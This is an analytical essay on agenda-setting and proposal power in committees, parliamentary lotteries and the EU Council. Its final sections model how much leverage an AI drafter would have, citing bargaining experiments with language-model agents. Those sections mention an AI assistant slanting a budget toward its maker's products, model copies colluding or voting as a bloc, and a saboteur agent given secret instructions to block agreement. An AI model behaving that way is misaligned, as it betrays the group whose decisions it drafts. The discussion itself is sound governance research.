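A committee seat was associated with an extra $49 million in 1991 and $25 million in 1998. But committee members' districts may need more roads, and might have received extra money even without the seat. Adjusting for district size, income, industries and urban population reduces the differences only slightly, to about $47 million and $24 million.

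Knight also followed 394 districts from one bill to the next, as 35 gained a seat on the committee and 26 lost one. The districts don't match exactly because their boundaries changed in 1992. On average, having a seat was worth about $33 million, close to the estimate from comparing members with non-members across both years. Another method, based on the fact that newly elected members were more likely to join the committee, gave almost the same figure, but the estimate is too imprecise to add much.

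### How the committee compares with a lottery

To compare these sums with theory, Knight adapted Baron and Ferejohn's model to a committee. One committee member writes the proposal and gives every committee member the same amount. If the proposal fails, each outsider has some chance of joining the committee that writes the next one.

If outsiders had no such chance, the committee could keep everything, about $97 million per member in 1991 and $108 million in 1998. If members were instead perfectly patient and a failed vote replaced the entire committee, then given how many districts received money, a committee member should still have got at least $57 million more than an outsider in 1991 and at least $20 million more in 1998.

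The actual difference in 1991 was below that minimum, so the committee took less than the model predicts under any odds. In 1998, the difference was within the range. It matches the model's prediction if the House drew a new committee after every failed vote, with equal chances for everyone, and members had a δ of 0.98.

This is odd because everyone had reason to expect a rejected bill to go back to the same committee, and a standing committee should have been able to take far more than one that a lottery could replace. The comparison suggests that a lottery might have changed which districts received the extra money without reducing the amount much. This is only suggestive, however, because the comparison takes as given that 82 percent of districts received something in 1998, while under the model a bare majority would have been enough.

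Knight suggests the committee was protecting its bill from rivals. Graham wanted to remove the projects, the Senate's bill initially had none, and President Clinton had threatened a veto. Groseclose and Snyder (1996) showed that a large coalition can be cheaper than a bare majority when a rival can try to buy off some of its members. The veto threat alone cannot explain the coalition's size, since overriding a veto takes only two-thirds of the votes.

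The House also had to approve the restriction on amendments, and did so by 302 votes to 102 in 1991 and 357 to 61 in 1998. Many members outside the committee voted for the restriction even though it strengthened the committee. In both years they voted after the list of projects was public, and members whose districts received more money were more likely to vote for the restriction. An outsider with a project on the list could lose it if the list were reopened. A group that wants a fair vote on its amendment rules should therefore vote before anyone has seen the proposal.

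### Committee members and their chairs

Berry and Fowler (2016), in *Cardinals or Clerics?*, reached a different conclusion about ordinary committee members. They used decades of federal spending data to compare changes in the money going to members who joined or left a committee with changes over the same period for members who did neither.

In the two Congresses from 2007 to 2010, senators on the Appropriations Committee, which handles annual spending bills, secured about twice as much money for named local projects as other senators did. But senators who joined the committee halfway through that period had already been getting nearly as much before they joined. Across Congress as a whole, Berry and Fowler found that a seat on a key committee brought little extra spending. Even a seat on the agriculture subcommittee brought no detectable increase in agricultural spending.

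The chairs of Appropriations subcommittees were an exception and brought home significantly more money, but only from programmes that their own subcommittees handled. According to Berry and Fowler's summary for the *American Journal of Political Science*, the same was true of the senior minority-party member on each subcommittee. That member doesn't control the draft, so at least part of the advantage probably comes from bargaining with the chair rather than from the right to propose.

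These findings can be reconciled with Knight's. In the two bills he studied, a committee wrote a list of projects that was largely protected from amendment. Berry and Fowler looked at nearly all federal spending, much of which no committee divides project by project. A committee seat seems to help a member most when the committee decides who gets what. Not all the evidence on ordinary members agrees, though. A Niskanen Center podcast, *Do Congressional Committees Still Make Policy?*, reports that the political scientist Leah Rosenstiel found committee members still changing policy to benefit their states.

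Berry and Fowler (2018), in *Congressional committees, legislative influence, and the hegemony of chairs*, used the same kind of comparison to study influence beyond spending, including how far members' bills got, how much campaign money members received, and how much their former staff could earn as lobbyists. Ordinary committee seats again made little difference, but becoming a chair made a large one. A new chair's bills did much better than before for as long as she held the position. Donors often began giving more just before a member became chair.

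Not all of this is proposal power as defined here. Berry and Fowler (2016), writing for the London School of Economics, point out that chairs also control most committee staff and can schedule or block hearings. A chair who can prevent a vote can extract concessions in a way that the proposer in the $25 game cannot. A legislature that drew its proposers by lot but left these other powers with a permanent chair might reduce the chair's influence much less than it expected.

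Chairs have also become less productive as lawmakers. In 2019 and 2020, House committee chairs had an average of only 1.3 of their own bills become law, and eight of the 23 chairs had none, according to Vanderbilt University (2021). But chairs who pass few of their own bills can still get a lot of money for their districts. Roll Call (2025) found that senior Republicans on the House Appropriations Committee dominated the list of members with the most money for local projects in the 2026 spending bills, with a subcommittee chair at the top.

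In those bills, Republicans had 62 percent of the money but only 38 percent of the projects, so their average project received more than two and a half times as much as a Democrat's. Knight found no advantage for the majority party in the transport bills. The 2026 figures are a simple comparison and don't measure how much of the gap comes from control of the draft. Still, the proposer may be a party rather than a committee.

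### Three parliaments that draw lots

Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom all use draws to let members outside the government bring forward their own proposals.

| | Canada | New Zealand | UK House of Commons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Members who are not ministers or parliamentary secretaries | Members outside the government | Backbench members |
| What is drawn | The order of all eligible names | Bills | 20 names |
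| When | At the start of each parliament | At regular intervals | Early in each session |
| What the winner gains | Time for a debate and vote on a bill or motion | The right to introduce the bill | Priority for debate on certain Fridays |

Canada adopted its lottery in 2004. Members take turns in the order drawn until the session ends, often before everyone has had a turn. Of the 1,266 places drawn between 2004 and 2019, 599 were early enough for the member to make a proposal, and members did so in 573 of those cases.

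Since the order is fixed at the start, Canadian members know well ahead who will propose next. In Ali and colleagues' theorem, that knowledge lets the current proposer take everything. It has no such effect in Canada because members propose separate measures instead of taking turns to divide the same prize. One member may want to change the criminal law and the next may want a national day of remembrance. Voting down the first proposal doesn't help the second member, who gets her turn either way.

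For the same reason, the lottery does not protect voting members as a late draw does in Baron and Ferejohn's model. In Canada, a no vote leaves the law as it was and does not improve the member's chances of proposing, so choosing the proposer by lot does not increase what the proposer must offer for anyone's vote. The member's choice resembles that of Romer and Rosenthal's residents voting on a school budget.

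New Zealand's procedure resembles the $25 experiment in that members write their bills before the draw. But *Legislative Activity and Private Benefits* (2016) explains that these bills should have only a minor effect on public finances. That rules out most proposals to divide a large sum of money, where theory predicts the greatest proposal power.

### Does winning the draw help members get re-elected?

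Because chance decides who wins, researchers can compare winners with losers without worrying that winners were more ambitious or more popular to begin with. Loewen, Koop, Settle and Fowler (2014) did this for 404 eligible members in the first two Canadian parliaments with a lottery, from 2004 to 2008. Winning made little difference on average, but among members of the governing party, winners received 2.73 percentage points more of the vote at the next election than losers.

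A plausible explanation is that voters reward members for getting things done, which would make a turn to propose worth more to members whose proposals are likely to be adopted. Over the longer period, the House adopted 63 percent of proposals by members of the governing party and 23 percent of those by the opposition.

The pattern did not last. In each of the next four parliaments, winning helped members of the governing party less than it helped opposition members, although these differences were uncertain. Across all six parliaments, the estimated benefit is 0.06 percentage points for members of the governing party and 0.6 points for all members. The 95 percent confidence interval for all members runs from −0.4 to 1.6, so the true effect could well be zero. An effect at the top of that range would have changed the result in about 5 percent of the races.

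Canadians mostly vote for parties, which makes the small effect less surprising. Members may still value the right to propose, since they may care more about the law they want to change than about a few hundred votes. But the best evidence that the lottery gave members of the governing party a special electoral advantage disappears in the larger sample.

In New Zealand, winning the draw seems to improve a member's standing with voters. Williams and Indridason (2017) found that survey respondents approved more of members representing local districts if the draw had picked their bills. Members at greater risk of losing their seats were also more likely to enter a bill, so researchers have to compare the winners with others who entered, not with all members. This makes a fair comparison harder than in Canada, where the draw includes everyone who is eligible. The two countries' results don't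 necessarily conflict, because approval in a survey is different from votes in an election.

Members may also benefit financially. *Legislative Activity and Private Benefits* used the New Zealand draw to show that proposing a successful bill increases the gifts and payments members receive from private sources. An honest draw prevents anyone from buying a place in advance, but it doesn't prevent private sources from giving gifts or payments to the members who win.

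### A winning number is not a vote

A member drawn to propose a bill still needs debate time and enough votes to pass it, and the government usually controls both. Williams and Indridason (2014) note in *Luck of the Draw?* that in most parliamentary systems the government tightly controls the legislative agenda and few members' bills succeed. The same is true in Canada, where most private members' bills fail (Policy Options, 2023).

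In the UK, even a member who wins a high place in the draw may not get a vote on her bill, because opponents can keep talking until the time runs out. Supporters can force an end to the debate only if at least 100 members vote to do so, and many members are away in their constituencies on Fridays, when these bills are debated. The draw therefore gives a British member less power than a proposer has in Baron and Ferejohn's model, where a proposal under a closed rule always goes to a vote.

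The timing of the British draw also makes it easy for others to supply the proposal. Members enter their names first and choose a bill after the draw, so ministers and campaign groups can wait to see who wins and then offer a ready-made bill. Many winners have good reason to accept, since they may have little experience of drafting laws and a bill the government supports is much less likely to run out of time.

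The law that legalised abortion in much of Britain began with a draw. David Steel, then a young Liberal member, came third in the draw of 1966, and campaigners for abortion reform persuaded him to take up their cause. The lottery gave them an opening they might not otherwise have had, but the government still decided how much time the bill got, and it became law in 1967 only after the government provided extra time.

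New Zealand draws bills instead of members' names, which makes it harder for a campaign group to recruit the winner after the draw. Suppose 60 members each enter a bill and the parliament draws one. A group that has persuaded one member to enter its bill has a 1-in-60 chance of having it drawn. If the parliament drew a name first, the group could direct all its effort at that member. But a large party could still prepare a bill for each of its members, and if it supplied 30 of the 60 bills, it would have an even chance of having written the one drawn.

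Under all of these lotteries, the government still proposes the budget and other major legislation. The draws give ordinary members a worthwhile chance to raise matters the government has neglected, but even a perfectly fair annual draw for members' bills could leave the government's proposal power almost untouched.

### The rotating presidency of the EU Council

The best-known example of rotation is probably the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the 27 member states negotiate and adopt laws. Its presidency passes to another country every six months, in an order governments have settled until 2030. Ireland holds it in the second half of 2026, and Lithuania takes over in January 2027. The presiding country chairs most Council meetings, influences how much time each subject gets, and drafts compromises when governments disagree.

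On paper, Ali and colleagues' theorem seems to apply here, because everyone knows which country is next and many decisions need only a qualified majority, usually 55 percent of the countries representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population.

But the presidency is much weaker than the proposer in that theorem. The European Commission, the EU's executive, normally has the sole right to propose new laws, and most of them also need the European Parliament's approval. The presidency can change the wording of a compromise, but it cannot make a take-it-or-leave-it offer by itself. Governments that dislike its draft can wait for the next presidency's, though they may then have to make concessions to the country that holds it.

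Each country holds the presidency equally often in the long run, but some turns come at much better moments than others. Negotiations over a law often last longer than the six-month term, so a country may preside while officials are still discussing technical details and hand over just before the final bargain. With 27 members, its next turn is more than 13 years away.

Negotiating the EU's long-term budget comes closest to dividing a fixed sum, but rotation has little effect on who leads the talks. National leaders settle the main terms in the European Council, a separate body whose president serves for two and a half years and can be reappointed once. The budget usually covers seven years, or 14 rotating presidencies, and every government has to agree to it.

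## Would drawing the drafter at random limit an AI agent's leverage?

Some groups leave the drafting to someone who has no vote. The European Commission proposes laws but doesn't vote on them in the Council, and many committees approve texts that a secretariat has written. An AI system can do the same job. A group that worries about the AI's influence could let members write some of the proposals and choose each drafter by lottery.

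### A drafter without a vote

Baron and Ferejohn's model needs only a small change to cover this case. The calculation below is an illustration, not a published result. It assumes that the drafter wants as much as possible of a fixed prize. The company that runs an AI system might want money even though the system itself has no use for it. For example, an assistant that drafts a city's software budget could favour its maker's products.

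In each round, the drafter proposes with probability r. Otherwise, one of the n voters proposes, and each is equally likely to be chosen. The group draws late, and a proposal needs q yes votes from the n voters. Before a draw, the drafter's expected share is w and each voter's is v. The drafter and the voters together divide the whole prize, so v = (1 − w)/n.

The drafter has to win q votes at a price of δv each, which is one more than a voter needs to buy. When a voter proposes, she gives the drafter nothing, because it has no vote to sell. Therefore

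w = r(1 − qδv),

and substituting for v gives

w = r(1 − qδ/n) / (1 − rqδ/n).

The table shows the result for five voters, a quota of three and a δ close to 1.

| Drafter's chance of proposing | Drafter keeps when it proposes | Drafter's expected share | Each voter's expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 9/10 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| 1/2 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| 1/6 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

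A drafter that proposes half of the time expects 0.29, not 0.50. It loses half of its turns, and it also has to offer a share to voters who used to accept nothing. If it has the same one-in-six chance of proposing as everyone else, it expects less than half of what a voter does.

A less patient group gets slightly less protection. With a δ of 0.9, the drafter expects 0.32 if it proposes half the time and 0.08 if it proposes one time in six. Requiring unanimity lowers these figures to 0.09 and 0.02, but it does not limit a drafter that proposes every time.

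The voters gain this much only if they get another late draw when a proposal fails. If the first vote is final and everyone gets nothing when it fails, the drafter keeps the whole prize whenever it is drawn, so its expected share is r. The same is true under majority rule if the group names each proposer one round early.

### When several drafters are really one

All of this depends on measuring r correctly. Suppose the five voters add three AI systems to the draw, and all eight have equal chances. The three systems' combined expected share of the prize is 0.19. If they work for three different companies, each company's expected share is about 0.06. If they are copies of one model working for the same company, that company's expected share is the full 0.19. It would rise to 0.29 with five copies and 0.55 with fifteen. Anyone who can add names to the list can therefore undo the lottery's limit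 on leverage, so a group should allot chances to the interests behind the systems and not to each system.

A model can also draft more often than the list shows if voters submit proposals it wrote. Suppose the list has one AI drafter, with a one-in-six chance of being drawn, and two of the five voters submit whatever the same model writes for them. The model then writes half of all proposals, and its expected share is about 0.40, more than the 0.29 in the table. Because those two voters never propose anything for themselves, they expect nothing from waiting and will accept a proposal that gives them nothing. The model therefore has to offer a share to only one of the other three voters. Those three expect 0.20 each, and the two who rely on the model expect nothing.

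Real voters would presumably notice a draft that gave them nothing, but they might not notice one that gave them slightly less than they could have had.

The lottery fails more completely if one interest also controls enough votes. Suppose it controls three of the five voters and the quota is three. It can pass its own proposals without anyone else, and nothing can pass without at least one of its votes. If it proposes with probability p, its expected share b is

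b = p + (1 − p)δb, which means b = p / [1 − (1 − p)δ].

With a δ of 0.9 and a 60 percent chance of proposing, the bloc expects 0.94. If its chance is cut to 10 percent, it still expects 0.53, or 0.92 if δ is 0.99, because it can refuse everyone else's proposals and wait for its own turn.

Copies of a model don't automatically vote as a bloc. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) cites work by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) that shows language models colluding. But copies instructed to represent different groups can also vote down each other's proposals, as they did in the experiments closest to the problem of an AI drafter.

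### A model that controls the ballot

In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Fuad Ali (2026) had a language model play three representatives, each told to get the best payoff for its own group. (He is not the author of *Recognition for sale*.) One representative publicly requested a plan, another chose the single plan to put to a vote, and all three voted on it. If the plan failed, each group received a known fallback.

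The table shows the payoffs in one of the games, which required unanimity.

| Plan | First group (drafter) | Second group (made the request) | Third group | Groups that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 51 | 58 | 60 | 3 |
| Offered | 77 | 33 | 71 | 2 |
| Other compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 3 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 0 |

The drafter chose the plan that would have given its own group 77. The second representative voted no, so everyone got the fallback, which gave the drafter's group 41. The group would have got 51 if the drafter had granted the request, or 57 if it had offered the other compromise.

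This was typical. In the final experiment, Qwen3-Next-80B played 60 games with menus of this kind. In all 60, the representative whose group stood to lose from the drafter's favourite plan asked for a plan that would benefit everyone. In each game, two copies of the drafter saw the same payoffs, the same request and a reminder that the plan needed three yes votes. Only one copy also saw how many groups would gain under each plan.

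The number of games that ended with a plan that benefited everyone rose from 6 of 60 without those counts to 31 of 60 with them. That is a difference of about 42 percentage points, with a conservative 95 percent interval from 19 to 59. In 26 games, the players agreed on such a plan only with the counts, and in one game they did so only without them.

The voters did not cause the problem. They never saw the counts, but they did see how each offer compared with their own fallback. They approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the threatened representative vetoed all 83 that would have reduced its group's points.

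Two of the four plans benefited everyone, so a drafter choosing at random would have offered one of them about half the time. The actual drafter did much worse than that without the counts and no better with them. Putting every request straight to a vote would have offered a plan that benefited everyone in all 60 games. The counts may not have taught the drafter to consider votes, since it could have succeeded by picking any plan marked with a three. In its 31 successes, it chose the requested plan 17 times and the compromise that gave its own group more 14 times.

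An earlier experiment with another model, GPT-4.1, compared voting rules. In 12 games the groups' interests conflicted, and only one of the eight plans on each menu would have benefited everyone. Each game had two final votes under each rule, one after the drafter had seen only the plans that the others nominated and one after it had also seen their messages. Under majority rule, a plan passed in 15 of 24 votes, and each left at least one group worse off than its fallback. Under unanimity, only two plans passed, and both benefited everyone. The other representatives never nominated the plan that would have benefited everyone in these games, so the drafter was not solely responsible for leaving it off the ballot.

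Fuad Ali did not test a random or rotating drafter. Suppose the drafter in the table's game were drawn at random, each drafter chose the plan that gave its own group the most, and every voter compared that plan with the fallback. The first and third representatives would both offer the plan that hurts the second group. The second would offer the plan it requested.

Under unanimity, an equal draw would then produce an agreement one time in three, and the second group's average payoff would rise from 42 to about 47. Under majority rule, the harmful plan would still pass two times in three, because two of the three drafters have the same reason to sacrifice the second group. That group would average about 41, which is more than the 33 it gets with a permanent drafter but still slightly less than its fallback.

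This calculation covers a single game, and the experiments were narrow. Every payoff was public, the menus were short, a failed first proposal ended the game, and one model played all three roles. The counts were tested in an actual vote with only one model and only under unanimity. Even so, the experiments suggest that a group can get better proposals by showing its drafter who gains from each plan, which is much easier than changing who drafts.

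### How much models ask for

Qwen's drafter asked for too much. In other settings, models have asked for surprisingly little, which would leave a lottery less power to limit.

Araujo and Uhlig tested six models in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can only accept or refuse. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. The game is the simplest case of a permanent proposer, and a selfish proposer should keep nearly everything. People usually offer slightly more than 40 percent. The table shows average answers over sums from $10 to $10,000.

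| Model | Share it offered | Lowest share it said it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

On average, every model offered more than the minimum it would have accepted itself. In most explanations for the most generous offers, rejection was the main danger. One version of this reasoning led to a recommendation to keep $1 and give away $9, which no theory of selfish bargaining supports.

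Within these averages, offers varied widely by role. The larger Llama model offered another AI about 92 percent of $10 when playing for itself, but only about 20 percent when advising a person. A group therefore can't assume that a model that seems generous in a test will stay generous when it drafts for a client.

Models also conceded a lot in a trading game in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Three players held coloured chips that each valued differently. They took turns in a fixed order, drawn at random at the start, until each had proposed three trades. The study compared 216 people with groups of models playing the same games.

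In the version with three colours, groups using GPT-4o captured 62 percent of the possible gains from trade, and groups of people captured 59 percent. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, while the models often offered more, sometimes five chips for one. Some of the models' proposals would have lost them money. Other copies of the model usually accepted the proposals.

A purpose-built statistical program did better than either, reaching up to 80 percent. It always proposed trades that benefited itself, and the other players often refused. So the same right to propose was worth much more to a player that calculated what it could get. *GLEE* (2024), a set of economic games for testing language models, also suggests that the value of proposing depends on who proposes. In its two-player bargaining game, people did better than models when they made the first offer and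 worse when they had to respond to one.

These results come from trades and two-way splits, so they don't measure how much a model would keep after giving other members enough to win a majority. They suggest that most of the models tested so far get less out of the right to propose than theory allows. That is reassuring, but it may not last, because whoever deploys a model can change its instructions or replace it.

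### What if the voters are models too?

A lottery protects voters only if they refuse poor offers. If they accept the first offer they see, the drafter can win their votes without giving them anything, and the drafter's expected share goes back to r.

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated a market where AI assistants bought meals and other services from AI agents that represented businesses. All the models they tested strongly favoured the first proposal they received. Responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. A buyer in a market can't vote a proposal down for everyone else, but whoever proposed first could easily exploit a committee of such agents.

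The first offer can also affect what comes later. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had models negotiate the sale of a car, with ten terms to settle. In the 123 agreements for one type of car, the final price followed the opening price closely and had little to do with how much either side cared about the price. The researchers didn't assign opening prices at random, so this doesn't prove that the openings caused the results. But if they did, a lottery has a weakness that the standard model leaves out. After a failed vote, everyone still remembers the first draft, and the next proposer may start from it.

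Knowing what the other side wanted didn't reliably help, either. When only the seller had this information, the buyer did better and the seller slightly worse than when neither had it. The sellers seem to have used the information to please the buyer, whereas a drafter would need to use it to find the members who would vote yes in return for the smallest concessions.

Not all models accept harmful offers so readily. In Fuad Ali's final experiment, the representatives played by Qwen rejected every harmful offer, but he had first screened the model for its ability to compare payoffs and had shown it the comparison. Other models refused too many offers in an experiment with rotating proposers.

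### Model agents that take turns

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, had five model agents negotiate over projects with terms such as budget, location and compensation. The agents proposed in turn, for up to 15 rounds, and a deal needed four of the five votes. One agent had secret instructions to prevent any agreement. In every game, at least one possible deal was acceptable to the other four, who could have passed it without the saboteur's vote.

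In the main version, which included two agents told to bargain hard, groups using Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a deal in 47 percent of games and groups using Grok 4.1 Fast in about 42 percent. Deals took more than 12 rounds on average. The hard bargainers rejected more than 70 percent of proposals that met their own minimum.

Other models nearly always reached a deal, but they sometimes accepted bad ones. For example, GPT-5.4 Mini without its reasoning mode reached a deal in almost all games, but in about two-thirds of them at least one player accepted less than their minimum.

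Rotation gave the saboteur as many turns as everyone else. When agents kept scores of how far they trusted each other, they learned to identify the saboteur within a few games and voted for its proposals only 15 to 28 percent of the time. But the scores reliably raised the agreement rate, by up to 23 percentage points, only when the agents also had instructions on how to use them. A lottery limits a drafter who wants too much, but like rotation, it still gives turns to a member who wants the group to fail.

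Sarker and colleagues used the same order of turns in every version of the experiment, so their results can't show the effect of rotation. Their framework builds on the one in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023), where agents speak in a new random order each round but one leading party makes both the first and the last proposal. Because that party always has the final draft, the random speaking order does little to limit its leverage.

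No published experiment appears to have compared permanent, rotating and randomly drawn proposers in the same game played by model agents. Predictions about how a lottery would affect an AI drafter therefore rest on theory and on experiments with people.

### Drafters that only mediate

Many proposals for using AI in group decisions give it a different job. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025) describes an AI mediator that helps a community write a shared document, such as a constitution. Each member starts with an ideal text. The mediator picks two coalitions and suggests a compromise between their texts, giving more weight to the larger coalition. Members then vote on whether to move to the compromise, and the process stops when one coalition contains a majority.

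*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) applies a similar idea to legislation. A model drafts several statements meant to bridge the positions of agents that stand in for lawmakers. The agents rate every draft, one draft becomes that round's statement, and the ratings guide the next round's drafts. The process runs for five rounds.

Neither mediator wants a share of anything, so the formula for w doesn't apply. Drawing the drafter by lot could even do harm. Suppose a neutral AI system would always propose an equal division among five voters, but the group draws the drafter by lot instead, giving the system a one-in-six chance. With a quota of three, a selfish voter who wins the draw leaves two colleagues with nothing, so the group would get an equal division in only one decision out of six.

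A mediator without a stake still makes choices that matter. Briman and colleagues' mediator needs to know everyone's ideal text, and a setting determines whether it tends to approach coalitions near the centre of opinion first. Whoever controls that setting has some control over the agenda. When one model writes all the candidate texts, members can choose among them but can't add one it left out, much like Romer and Rosenthal's voters. Letting members put their own text on the ballot would address this more directly than a lottery, and would have no downside while the mediator was doing its job well.

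### Would stronger models play closer to the theory?

It is an open question whether more capable models would share as equally as people do in experiments.

Some evidence suggests that AI agents bargain more as theory predicts than people do. GPT-5 mini came closest to the selfish prediction in the ultimatum game, both as a proposer and as a responder. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations in which models playing a buyer and a seller took turns making offers. The patience assigned to each side in its instructions explained 90 percent of the differences in how they divided the gains that the experiment was designed to produce. The theory of alternating offers predicts that patience should matter most, but Baranski and Morton found that people's proposals hardly responded to it. Weak models accepted contracts that lost one side money in 19 percent of negotiations,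 and the strongest never did.

The same experiment also offers evidence against the idea. In equilibrium, negotiations should have ended after 1.25 rounds on average, but they took 2.98. The strongest models took longer than the weakest and created more total value by searching longer. The division also depended on which company had made the model. When copies of a model negotiated with each other, buyers got an average of 40 percent of the gains with OpenAI's models and 70 percent with Alibaba's. This difference looks more like a habit from training than a step towards equilibrium.

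An AI drafter's leverage may depend heavily on who votes. If proposers offer equal splits partly to hedge against uncertainty about votes, as Agranov and colleagues argue, a strong model bargaining with copies of itself would need the hedge less, because it could probably predict their votes quite well. A model drafting for human voters would face the same uncertainty as a human drafter, so its best offer might still be close to an equal split with one partner, however well it reasons.

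If this is right, the timing of the draw would matter most in committees made up of models. Publishing the draw early made almost no difference among students, but it could let a capable model take the entire prize. This is only an inference, but it would be easy to test. Five copies of a model could divide a fixed sum under majority rule, first with a late draw and then with each proposer named a round early.
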